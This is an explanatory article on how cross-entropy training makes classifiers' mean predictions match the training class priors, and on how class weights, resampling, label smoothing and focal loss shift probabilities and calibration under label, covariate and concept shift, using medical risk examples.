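# How cross-entropy training affects predicted class priors and calibration under distribution shift

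## Predicted probabilities, calibration and kinds of distribution shift

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as a scan or an email, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. Neural network classifiers learn from labelled examples, usually by minimising cross-entropy. Their probabilities matter when people act on them. For example, a doctor who treats every patient above a 20% risk needs accurate risk estimates as well as a correct ranking of patients. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It depends as much on the population as on the model, so a classifier that is well calibrated on data like its training data may be poorly calibrated elsewhere. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on.

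### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a typical network computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. For class k the logit is

z_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k

where h(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the input x, w_k is a list of weights, and b_k is the bias term, a number that belongs to the class and stays the same whatever the input. The softmax function then converts the K logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

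p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, the first logit minus the second is the log-odds of the first class, log(p/(1−p)), where p is that class's probability. The bias terms therefore shift the log-odds by the same amount for every input. If the first bias is 2.20 lower than the second, an input whose features favour neither class gets a p of 10%. Features that add 2.20 to the log-odds raise p to 50%, and features that add 4.40 raise it to 90%.

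Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average, over the n training examples, of the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the true label:

cross-entropy = −(1/n) × the sum over all examples of log p(true label given input)

With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy loss on an example is 0.22 if the model gives the true label a probability of 0.8, 2.30 if it gives 0.1, and infinite if it gives zero. The loss on a single example does not depend on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong labels, but the average loss over examples with different labels does. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), compares the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which have the same loss on a single example of class 1. If 80% of a population of look-alike inputs belong to class 1 and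 20% to class 2, the first prediction has an average loss of 0.50 and the second 0.64. A measure is a proper scoring rule when no prediction does better on average than the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, meaning that its expected value reaches its minimum only when the model recovers the true probability of each label given the input, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes.

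### Class prior and mean prediction

The class prior is the share of each class in a population, and the training class prior is that share among the training labels. If 100 of 1,000 training patients have a disease, the training class prior is 10% for the disease and 90% for its absence. The mean prediction is the average probability the model assigns to each class over a set of inputs. It can differ from the class prior, which depends only on the labels.

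A ten-example dataset in the survey by Silva Filho and colleagues shows how far apart they can be:

| Number of examples | Predicted probabilities for classes 1, 2, 3 | True labels in classes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 | 3, 1, 0 |
| 6 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 3, 2 |

The mean prediction is (0.72, 0.16, 0.12), and the actual class frequencies are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The model puts far too much probability on class 1.

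### Levels of calibration

Weather forecasters checked calibration long before machine learning existed. A table Hallenbeck published in 1920 groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts of 40 to 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were a little low. This check requires a group of forecasts rather than a single one, and the levels of calibration differ in how they group predictions.

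Calibration in the large treats the whole population as one group and requires only that the mean prediction equal the class frequencies. The ten-example model above does not meet even this requirement.

Confidence calibration concerns the highest probability in each prediction, called the model's confidence. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Classwise calibration applies to each class separately. Among all inputs to which the model gives a 30% chance of class 2, 30% should belong to class 2, and the same should hold for every class and every percentage. Complete calibration, which the survey calls multiclass calibration, groups inputs by the entire list of probabilities. Among inputs for which the model outputs 70%, 10% and 20%, the three classes should occur in those proportions.

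This order runs only roughly from weak to strong. Complete calibration implies the other three, and classwise calibration implies calibration in the large, but classwise calibration does not imply confidence calibration, and confidence calibration does not imply calibration in the large. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 predictions that are classwise calibrated but not confidence calibrated, since the 20 predictions with a confidence of 0.4 are right only 35% of the time. Confidence calibration can also hold while the mean prediction is wrong. For example, a two-class model might give class A 80% on half of its inputs and class B 80% on the other half. If it is right on 60% of its A predictions and all of its B predictions, its confidence of 80% matches its overall accuracy. Yet its mean prediction for class A is 50%, while only 30% of the inputs belong to A.

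Medical statisticians use slightly different levels of calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, list mean, weak, moderate and strong calibration. Mean calibration is calibration in the large. Weak calibration also requires that predicted risks are on average neither too extreme nor too modest. Moderate calibration requires predicted risks to match observed rates, so that 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. Strong calibration requires a correct risk for every combination of patient characteristics, a goal they describe as utopian. It is stricter than complete calibration, which checks only the average across patients who receive the same prediction, even if their characteristics differ. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), however, in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, use "complete calibration" to mean a match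 with the true probability at each individual input.

### Measuring calibration, and a calibrated model of no use

In practice, hardly any two inputs receive exactly the same probability, so expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins of similar confidence. Guo and colleagues calculate it by taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. In the ten-example dataset, four predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.75, and six have a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.17. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.43, or 0.32. A classwise version bins the probabilities of each class separately and averages over classes. The number of bins can change either figure considerably.

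The Brier score needs no bins. For each example, it sums the squared differences between the predicted probability of each class and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. It runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for full confidence in a wrong class, though many authors report half of this. Like cross-entropy, it is a proper scoring rule, and it is the sum of a calibration loss and a refinement loss. The calibration loss measures how far predictions lie from the class frequencies among examples with the same prediction. The refinement loss measures how much examples of different classes receive the same prediction. For the ten examples, the Brier score is 0.71, made up of a calibration loss of 0.19, which recalibration could remove, and a refinement loss of 0.52, which it would not change.

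ECE covers only the calibration part, so a model that can't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones can score better than one that can. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and three models predict each patient's risk. The constant model gives everybody a 10% risk. The informative model gives 82% to a group of 100 patients, 82 of whom are ill, and 2% to the other 900, 18 of whom are ill. The overconfident model finds the same two groups but assigns them 91% and 1%.

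| Model | Mean prediction | ECE | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (10% for all) | 10% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.325 |
| Informative (82% or 2%) | 10% | 0 | 0.065 | 0.135 |
| Overconfident (91% or 1%) | 10% | 0.018 | 0.067 | 0.143 |

All three models are calibrated in the large. The constant model has the same ECE as the informative one and a lower ECE than the overconfident one, although it cannot distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. Its Brier score and cross-entropy are much worse than those of the other two. Meteorologists call the constant model the climatological forecast, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes it as perfectly calibrated and useless for decisions.

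A model can also rank patients well but predict the wrong probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues cite a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on two million British patients. AUC measures ranking as the chance that a random patient with the event gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. The two models had almost the same AUC, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham. But Framingham overestimated risk, so at a treatment threshold of 20% it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, against 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

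### Three kinds of distribution shift

The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each input x occurs together with each label y. It can be factored as p(y) × p(x given y), which corresponds to drawing a label from the class prior and then an input with that label, or as p(x) × p(y given x), which corresponds to drawing an input and then a label for it. The standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

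| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | the class prior, p(y) | the inputs within each class, p(x given y) |
| Covariate shift | which inputs occur, p(x) | the probability of each label given the input, p(y given x) |
| Concept shift | the link between input and label, p(y given x) | p(x), in the narrowest definition |

Label shift arises when a model moves from a university hospital to a regional one, where a smaller share of patients may have the disease, while the disease looks the same in both. It fits problems in which the class causes the features, as an illness causes its symptoms. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) warn in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that developers also cause label shift when they rebalance the classes for training, because the training class prior then differs from that of real patients.

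Castro and colleagues give an example of covariate shift from dermatology. Doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious under magnification, so a dataset with biopsy labels contains few harmless-looking lesions. If selection depends only on the image, the mix of images differs inside and outside the dataset, but the probability of cancer given the image is the same.

Differing definitions of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, are an example of concept shift. Outside researchers tested a sepsis model from Epic, a vendor of hospital records software, on data that used a more careful definition of sepsis. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, attribute part of the model's poor performance to this change. The same patient record could be labelled differently under the two definitions.

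Label shift and concept shift are easy to confuse because both change the probability of a label given the input. Suppose a finding on a scan appears in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients are ill, a patient with the finding has a 47% chance of being ill; if only 1% are ill, the chance is 7%. The disease and its definition are unchanged, and the new class prior accounts for the whole difference, which it cannot do in concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) accordingly characterises concept shift as a change in both the distribution of labels given inputs and the distribution of inputs given labels.

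Real shifts often mix these kinds. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) calls joint shifts "more common than not in healthcare". In the MIMIC-IV collection of hospital records, *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* found that the data of survivors and of non-survivors each changed over the years, which rules out pure label shift. Treating a shift as only one kind can be misleading, as with a heart disease model that Van Calster and colleagues discuss. Of the patients used to develop the model, 31% had obstructed coronary arteries, compared with 44% of those in Innsbruck, where other researchers later tested it. The higher frequency alone should have made a well-calibrated model's predictions too low, but they were too high, so either something else differed in Innsbruck or the model was miscalibrated from the start.

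Distinguishing the kinds of shift without labels from the new population requires assumptions. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a method that estimates the new class frequencies, adjusts for them, and attributes the shift to prevalence if no significant difference remains. This is a reasonable working rule, but it cannot prove that the shift is due to prevalence, because under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

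A classifier trained with cross-entropy learns from one joint distribution of inputs and labels, then makes predictions on data from others. How strongly do the class frequencies in the training data affect those predictions, for which inputs, and at what stage of training? When the class frequencies, the input distribution or the relationship between inputs and labels changes, how far and in which direction are the predicted probabilities wrong, both on average and at finer levels of calibration?

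## Why minimising cross-entropy reproduces the training label frequencies

When the inputs carry no information about the disease, cross-entropy training produces the constant model from the disease example, which gives all 1,000 patients a 10% risk. If they are informative, the predicted risks vary between patients, but their average over the training set is still 10%, provided that training reaches a minimum and one condition on the bias terms holds.

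### The best constant prediction

Suppose a share π of the training examples is positive, and a model must give every example the same probability q of being positive. Its average cross-entropy is

L(q) = −π log q − (1 − π) log(1 − q)

The slope of this function is (q − π) / (q(1 − q)). It is negative when q is below π, zero at π and positive above it, so the best constant prediction is the label frequency. When 10% of the labels are positive, the loss in nats (natural-log units) for several values of q is as follows.

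| Constant prediction q | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cross-entropy | 0.470 | 0.346 | 0.325 | 0.362 | 0.693 |

A model that starts out predicting 50% for everybody can therefore more than halve its loss without using the input at all.

The result holds for any number of classes. If class k has frequency f_k and the model always gives it probability q_k, the loss is the sum of −f_k log q_k over all classes. This equals the entropy of the label frequencies, which does not depend on the prediction, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the frequencies to the prediction. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the prediction matches the frequencies. It accounts for the 0.368-nat difference in the table between the losses for predictions of 50% and 10%. The optimal constant solution (OCS) is the single prediction that minimises the training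 loss when a model ignores its input. Under cross-entropy, the OCS is the training class prior.

Squared error has the same best constant prediction. Its average for a constant q is (q − π)² + π(1 − π), which is also lowest at π. The average absolute error is π + q(1 − 2π), so with 10% positives the best constant is 0%. The results differ because cross-entropy and squared error are strictly proper scoring rules and absolute error is not. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) uses a standard description of smooth, strictly proper losses for two classes, in which the slope of the loss is w(q)(q − 1) on a positive example and w(q)q on a negative one, where w(q) is some positive function. Averaged over the data, the slope is w(q)(q − π), which is zero only at the label frequency. For squared error w is the constant 2, and for cross-entropy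 it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which becomes very large near 0 and 1. The choice between the two affects how steeply the loss rises away from the label frequency, but not where its minimum is.

### The gradient of the bias terms

A real classifier's predictions vary with the input, so the second derivation concerns their average. For one example with true label y, the cross-entropy of a softmax model is

log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) − z_y

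A small increase in the logit z_k raises the first term at the rate p_k, the probability of class k. If k is the true label, it also lowers the loss at the rate 1 through the second term. The slope is therefore p_k − 1 for the true class and p_k for every other class. The bias b_k adds directly to z_k, so it has the same slope, and averaging over all training examples gives

slope of the loss in b_k = mean prediction for class k − label frequency of class k

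If the class biases are unconstrained and unpenalised, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each bias is zero at a minimum of the training loss. The mean predicted probability of each class over the training set then equals that class's label frequency, a property called calibration in the large. This also holds at any other point where the bias gradients are zero, even if the loss is not the lowest possible.

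In the ten-example dataset of Silva Filho and colleagues, the mean prediction is (0.72, 0.16, 0.12) and the label frequencies are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so the model is far from such a point. The three bias gradients are 0.32, −0.24 and −0.08. Gradient descent moves each parameter against its gradient, so a training step would lower the bias of class 1 and raise the other two.

The slope of the loss with respect to each last-layer weight is the average, over the training examples, of the same error times that weight's feature. At an unpenalised minimum, this average is zero. So if a feature is 1 for patients from a particular hospital and 0 for everyone else, the mean prediction for that hospital's patients also equals their label frequency.

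Actuaries call the match between predicted and observed totals the balance property, because it makes the sum of the prices in a fitted model equal the sum of the claims used to fit it. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, traces the result for generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, to Nelder and Wedderburn. It requires a particular pairing of loss and output function, known as the canonical link. Cross-entropy pairs with softmax, and squared error pairs with an unmodified linear output. If squared error is applied to a sigmoid output (the two-class softmax) instead, its gradient with respect to the bias is the average of 2(p − y)p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. This gives the most weight to errors on predictions near 50%, so the unweighted average error need not be zero at the minimum. Squared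 error has the same best constant prediction as cross-entropy in all cases, but it guarantees that the mean prediction matches the label frequency only with a linear output.

Neural networks often fail to match the training label frequencies exactly, even with the right pairing of output function and loss. *Bias regularization in neural network models for general insurance pricing* attributes this to early stopping, which ends training before the training loss reaches its minimum. *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) also notes that linear regression satisfies the balance property while networks fitted by stochastic gradient descent do not, and it multiplies the network's predictions by a single factor to restore balance. Stochastic gradient descent also updates the model on small random batches. In batches of 16 examples with 10% positives, the label frequency varies from batch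 to batch with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points, so the updates keep pushing the biases up and down.

Penalising the bias systematically shifts the mean prediction. If training adds 0.01 × b² to the loss of a two-class model with only a bias, the best constant prediction for data with 10% positives rises to about 14%, because the penalty pulls the bias towards zero, which corresponds to a prediction of 50%. In its teaching material on logistic regression, Google treats a gap between mean prediction and mean label as a sign of a fault, and lists overly strong regularisation as one possible cause. If 1% of emails are spam, for example, a model's predictions should average 1%, and an average of 20% means that something is wrong. By the derivation above, a penalty that excludes the bias can't produce such a gap on the training set at a minimum of the penalised loss, however strong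 the penalty is, although it can distort the predictions for particular groups.

Models without a free bias fitted by cross-entropy are not guaranteed to reproduce the training label frequencies. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) found that a forest's average prediction varies systematically with the number of predictors considered at each split and the sampling rate for the majority class.

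### The true probabilities as the minimiser

The third derivation applies the first one to each input separately. It assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give every input its own probability. For all patients with the same scan x, the prediction with the lowest cross-entropy is the fraction of them who are ill. Predicting p(y | x), the true probability of the label given the input, therefore minimises the whole loss.

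Averaged over all inputs, p(y given x) equals the class prior p(y), so a perfect model's average prediction also equals the prior. In the disease example, the informative model's risks of 82% and 2% average to 10% across all inputs.

On a finite training set, a flexible network that completely minimises its training loss will fit the labels themselves instead of their probabilities. Stopping training early can avoid this. In *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) prove that early-stopped shallow networks, trained by gradient descent on two-class data with noisy labels, approximate the true conditional probabilities as closely as desired, given enough data, steps and network width. The amounts needed grow with the complexity of those probabilities. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves a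 related result for logistic regression with more parameters than examples, where the best stopping time is always finite. However, the stopping time in its proof depends on the true parameters, so a practitioner could not calculate it.

These results put the second and third derivations in tension. With early stopping, the mean prediction no longer exactly matches the training label frequency, but in these settings the individual predictions are closer to the true probabilities. Whether the gap on the training set is zero or small is therefore weak evidence of how good the model is.

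### A matching mean and a miscalibrated model

The bias-gradient result applies only to the examples in the training set. Wüthrich stresses that it describes the fitting procedure and holds for any sample, whatever process generated the data. A logistic regression's average prediction therefore equals the training label frequency exactly, even if the records are mislabelled or the true relationship is far from logistic. In a new sample from the same population, the match is only approximate. With 1,000 training patients and a true prevalence of 10%, the training frequency itself has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. In a population with a different prevalence, the derivation does not guarantee that the average prediction matches the label frequency.

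A model that has memorised its training set satisfies the identity trivially. If it gives almost 100% to each of the 100 ill patients and almost 0% to each of the 900 healthy ones, its mean prediction is 10%, but we can't infer anything from this about its predictions for new patients. Networks do reach this state in practice. The appendix to *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* tracks the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The network classified every training image correctly by the 300th pass through the data, and its confidence on those images was still rising at the 350th.

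Even with unlimited data, a model's mean prediction can match the label frequency while its predictions are poorly calibrated at finer levels. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single input variable. Half of the examples are negative, with inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. Inputs below −1 are therefore always negative, and inputs above 1 are always positive. Half of all examples lie between −1 and 1, where the true probability of a positive label is 50% throughout.

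Logistic regression must fit this staircase with a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve that minimises cross-entropy has a slope of about 1.45 on the log-odds scale, so its predictions rise from 19% at −1 to 81% at 1, although the true probability is constant in that range. Its mean prediction equals the label frequency of 50%, but its predictions differ from the true probability by about 12 percentage points on average. Logistic regression could instead predict 50% everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated, but the cross-entropy would be 0.693, against about 0.424 for the miscalibrated curve. Minimising a proper loss can therefore favour a miscalibrated model over a calibrated one. Błasiok and colleagues object to the claim in the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, that logistic regression returns well-calibrated predictions by default, because this is not true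 in general.

They then identify an additional condition that is enough for perfect calibration. For a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing can lower its expected loss. Post-processing here means replacing each prediction with a function of that prediction, without looking at the input again. The proof uses the constant solution again. Among all inputs that receive a prediction of 30%, the best single replacement is the frequency of positives in that group. If this frequency is 30%, no replacement helps, and if it is 40%, replacing 30% with 40% lowers the loss. In the staircase example, replacing every prediction between 19% and 81% with 50%, and the rest with 0% or 100%, would cut the cross-entropy from 0.424 to 0.347.

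The bias-gradient result implies that adding a constant to all logits cannot reduce the training loss. Scaling all the logits by a common factor cannot reduce it either, because the model can already make that change by rescaling its last-layer weights. At its minimum, an unpenalised logistic regression therefore meets the standard that medical statisticians call weak calibration on its own training data. Neither change improves the staircase model's loss, but a nonlinear transformation of its logits can.

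No network can represent every possible post-processing function, including ones that jump abruptly, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for gradual adjustments. It limits how quickly an adjustment to the logit can change as the logit changes, and caps its size at 4. Let g be the most that any such adjustment could lower the expected cross-entropy, and let e be a calibration error defined by the largest correlation between the model's errors and a smooth function of its logits. Then

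2e² ≤ g ≤ 4e

If no gradual adjustment to the model's predictions can lower the cross-entropy by more than 0.0002 nats, the calibration error e is at most 0.01. A bound also holds in the other direction, so a model must be noticeably miscalibrated if such an adjustment would lower its cross-entropy by a large amount.

This suggests why some large networks are well calibrated without special effort. A few additional layers can represent a gradual adjustment of the logits, so a network trained until such adjustments would barely lower the loss should have little calibration error left. Logistic regression lacks those layers. The inequality is proved for two classes and for population loss, but Błasiok and colleagues only conjecture that ordinary training removes the gains from such adjustments. The conjecture is more plausible for networks trained on very large datasets, where training lowers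 the population loss along with the training loss. Older image classifiers memorised small datasets, so their training loss gave little indication of how much a simple adjustment could still improve their predictions on new images.

### Class weights and resampling

Developers often change the training objective when one class is rare, which also changes the best constant prediction. The table gives the prediction that minimises each of several objectives for a group of inputs with a known share of positives. The 10% column also gives the best constant prediction for a training set with 10% positives.

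| Training objective | 10% positive | 50% positive | 90% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy or squared error | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Cross-entropy with weight 9 on positives | 50% | 90% | 98.8% |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing of 0.1 | 14% | 50% | 86% |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 31% | 50% | 69% |

Class weights multiply the loss on each example by a weight for its class. With weight w_k on class k, the best constant prediction for that class is proportional to w_k × f_k, where f_k is the class's frequency in the training data. If 10% of examples are positive and each counts nine times, positives and negatives have equal total weight, and the best constant prediction becomes 50%. The weight also multiplies the best predicted odds at each input by 9, which adds log 9 ≈ 2.20 to the log-odds.

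Weighting a class changes the mean prediction of an informative model less than it changes a constant prediction. With a weight of 9 on ill patients, the predictions of 82% and 2% in the disease example become 97.6% and 15.5%, and their mean over the 1,000 patients is 24%. The weighted mean, which counts each ill patient nine times, is 50%.

Caplin and colleagues tested the formula on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which carry a pneumonia label. They trained 121-layer convolutional networks with relative weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 on pneumonia, or ratios of 1, 9 and 99 to 1. The largest is close to the weighting in an earlier, well-known pneumonia detector. For each image, they averaged the predictions of 80 networks trained on data splits that held out that image for testing. They sorted the images into ten groups by average prediction and compared each group's prediction with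 its pneumonia rate.

Only the unweighted networks were calibrated. With the larger weights, predictions were far too high and close to those given by the formula, which turns a true probability of 1% into 8% at a ratio of 9 to 1 and 50% at 99 to 1. Inverting the formula brought the predictions back in line with the observed rates, so the weights had changed the reported probabilities predictably without destroying the information in them. The evidence is a comparison of plotted curves on one dataset, and averaging 80 networks probably helped because, as Caplin and colleagues acknowledge, it reduces the overconfidence of single networks.

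Resampling changes the label frequencies themselves. Including every positive example nine times gives the same loss as a weight of 9. Keeping a random ninth of the negatives gives the same balance but discards most of the data. SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates artificial positives at points between real ones.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, compared these three methods with making no correction. Their case study used 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for an ovarian or nearby tumour; 20% of the tumours were malignant. They fitted logistic regressions to 2,695 of the women, using age, lesion size and the number of small growths in the lesion, and tested them on the other 674. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant added to the predicted log-odds to correct their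 general level, so a negative intercept means the predictions are too high.

Standard logistic regression without correction had an intercept of 0.06. After balancing, the intercepts ranged from −1.32 to −1.50. This roughly matches the derivation, because raising the frequency from 19.2% in the training set to 50% adds 1.44 to the log-odds. Balancing barely changed how well the models ranked patients, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80 for every method.

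They also simulated 24 scenarios, varying the size of the training set, the number of predictors and the share of patients with the event. They repeated each scenario 2,000 times and evaluated the models on 100,000 new cases. The expected intercepts in the table follow from the change in log-odds alone.

| Share with the event | Expected intercept after balancing | Median intercept found |
|---|---|---|
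| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |

Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing never improved the median AUC, and undersampling often reduced it. Balancing also caused problems beyond a shift in log-odds. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent duplication, made predictions too extreme. Undersampling a set of 2,500 patients with 1% events left about 25 patients with the event and 25 without, too few for a standard logistic regression with 24 predictors to converge.

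People usually balance classes because a model trained on rare events seldom predicts a risk above 50%. In the ovarian data, the uncorrected model detected only 31% of malignant tumours at a threshold of 50%. Balancing raised detection to around 70% but caused more false alarms. Lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 19.2% did the same without distorting the probabilities. Accurate probabilities matter when doctors choose thresholds on clinical grounds. At thresholds of 30% or more, acting on the balanced models' risks would have done more harm through unnecessary treatment than good, so treating nobody would have been better.

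Van den Goorbergh and colleagues studied only logistic regression and left other models to later work. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared resampling methods and class weights for two kinds of tree ensemble on five datasets, with up to 70 majority examples for each minority example. Undersampling again harmed calibration, and the harm grew as the classes became more unequal, although at a ratio of 70 it came mainly from the tiny samples that remained, according to the paper. SMOTE harmed calibration more as the amount of oversampling increased, but the harm was small overall and, according to the paper, usually justified by better discrimination. This contradicts the logistic regression results, in which SMOTE did not improve discrimination. One possible reason is that tree ensembles have no bias term that training must match to the new label frequency, but the comparison doesn't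 establish this.

Heavy weighting also occurs in models intended for patients. The systematic review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a suicide model whose developers weighted people who died by suicide at 124/125 and everyone else at 1/125, which visibly affected its calibration curves. Those weights multiply the odds by 124, so a person with a true risk of 0.8% would receive a prediction of about 50%.

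### Label smoothing and focal loss

Label smoothing replaces each label with a mixture of that label and the uniform distribution. With smoothing of 0.1 and two classes, the targets for positive and negative examples become 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. For a constant prediction, cross-entropy depends on the targets only through their average, so the best constant prediction is the average target. If 10% of examples are positive, this is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%, or 14%. In general, with smoothing ε and K classes, it is (1 − ε)f_k + ε/K for class k, where f_k is the frequency of that class in the training labels.

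Class weights shift all log-odds in the same direction, whereas label smoothing pulls every prediction towards equal probabilities. If the classes are already equally common, label smoothing leaves the constant unchanged but still changes the individual predictions. In the two-class example, the minimiser stays between 5% and 95%, even for inputs whose label is certain.

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability of the true label and γ is a number chosen by the developer. Examples whose true label already gets a high probability therefore count for little. When γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that focal loss is not strictly proper for any positive γ. Its minimiser still ranks the classes correctly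 at each input, so it predicts the most probable class, but its probabilities are generally wrong. If the highest predicted probability is strictly between 50% and 100%, it is lower than the true probability of that class. With many classes and no clear favourite, it can be too high. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also derive a formula that recovers the true probabilities from the minimiser.

A loss with the wrong minimiser can still improve calibration in practice, because trained networks often don't end up at the population minimiser. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, had a calibration error of 17.5%, measured by ECE with equally filled bins. Focal loss with γ = 3 reduced the error to 5.1%. Charoenphakdee and colleagues explain such results by saying that the underconfidence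 caused by the loss offsets the network's overconfidence. But on a two-class set of film reviews, focal loss raised a language network's calibration error from 7.3% to 16.0%. The best correction was to double all the logits, which means that the predictions had become underconfident.

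## Why predictions stay near the class prior when the input says little

When an input carries little evidence about its class, its true class probabilities are close to the class prior. A model that has minimised cross-entropy perfectly predicts those probabilities, so its predictions are close to the prior too. This tendency to stay near the training class prior is called prior anchoring. It is correct when the evidence is weak, but a model that has missed strong evidence also predicts probabilities near the prior.

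### Bayes' rule in log-odds

Let π be the share of patients who are ill, 10% in the disease example. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a patient with input x is ill:

p(ill given x) = π × p(x given ill) / p(x)

The formula for being healthy has (1 − π) × p(x given healthy) on top and the same p(x) below. Dividing the first formula by the second removes p(x), and taking logs turns the products into a sum:

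log-odds of illness given x = log(π/(1 − π)) + log(p(x given ill) / p(x given healthy))

The first term is the log-odds of the prior, which is −2.20 for every patient when 10% are ill. The second is the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how common the input is among ill and healthy patients. An input equally common in both groups has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the log of 1 is zero, so the prediction stays at 10%. A finding that is twice as common among the ill raises the prediction to 18%, and one that is 100 times as common raises it to 92%. With more than two classes, the same sum holds for each pair of classes.

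In a network, the bias terms can hold the log-odds of the prior while the features supply the log-likelihood ratio. Training determines only their sum, so the weights may hold part of the prior without changing the predictions, for example if a feature has a large average value across all patients.

### Two calibrated tests for one disease

Suppose the only input is a medical test result. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative. The table shows results for two tests on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. One test is strong, with the same error rates as the scan finding in the label shift example, and the other is weak.

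| | Strong test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 80% and 90% | 55% and 55% |
| Patients who test positive | 170, of whom 80 are ill | 460, of whom 55 are ill |
| Log-likelihood ratio of a positive result | +2.08 | +0.20 |
| Risk after a positive result | 47.1% | 12.0% |
| Patients who test negative | 830, of whom 20 are ill | 540, of whom 45 are ill |
| Log-likelihood ratio of a negative result | −1.50 | −0.20 |
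| Risk after a negative result | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.212 | 0.323 |

Both sets of predictions are perfectly calibrated and average 10% over the 1,000 patients. The weak test moves each patient's log-odds by only 0.20, so its predictions stay within two percentage points of the prior. Its cross-entropy is barely below 0.325, the cross-entropy of the constant model that predicts 10% for everyone.

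With a cut-off of 50%, neither model ever predicts illness. When the prior is 10%, the risk exceeds 50% only if the likelihood ratio is above 9, and a positive result on the strong test has a ratio of 8. Both models therefore label all 1,000 patients healthy and are right 90% of the time, like the constant model. With a prior of 1%, the ratio would have to be above 99. Stronger evidence can overcome the prior. If a patient with a 10% prior tests positive twice on the strong test, and the errors of the two tests are independent, the ratios multiply to 64 and the risk rises to 88%.

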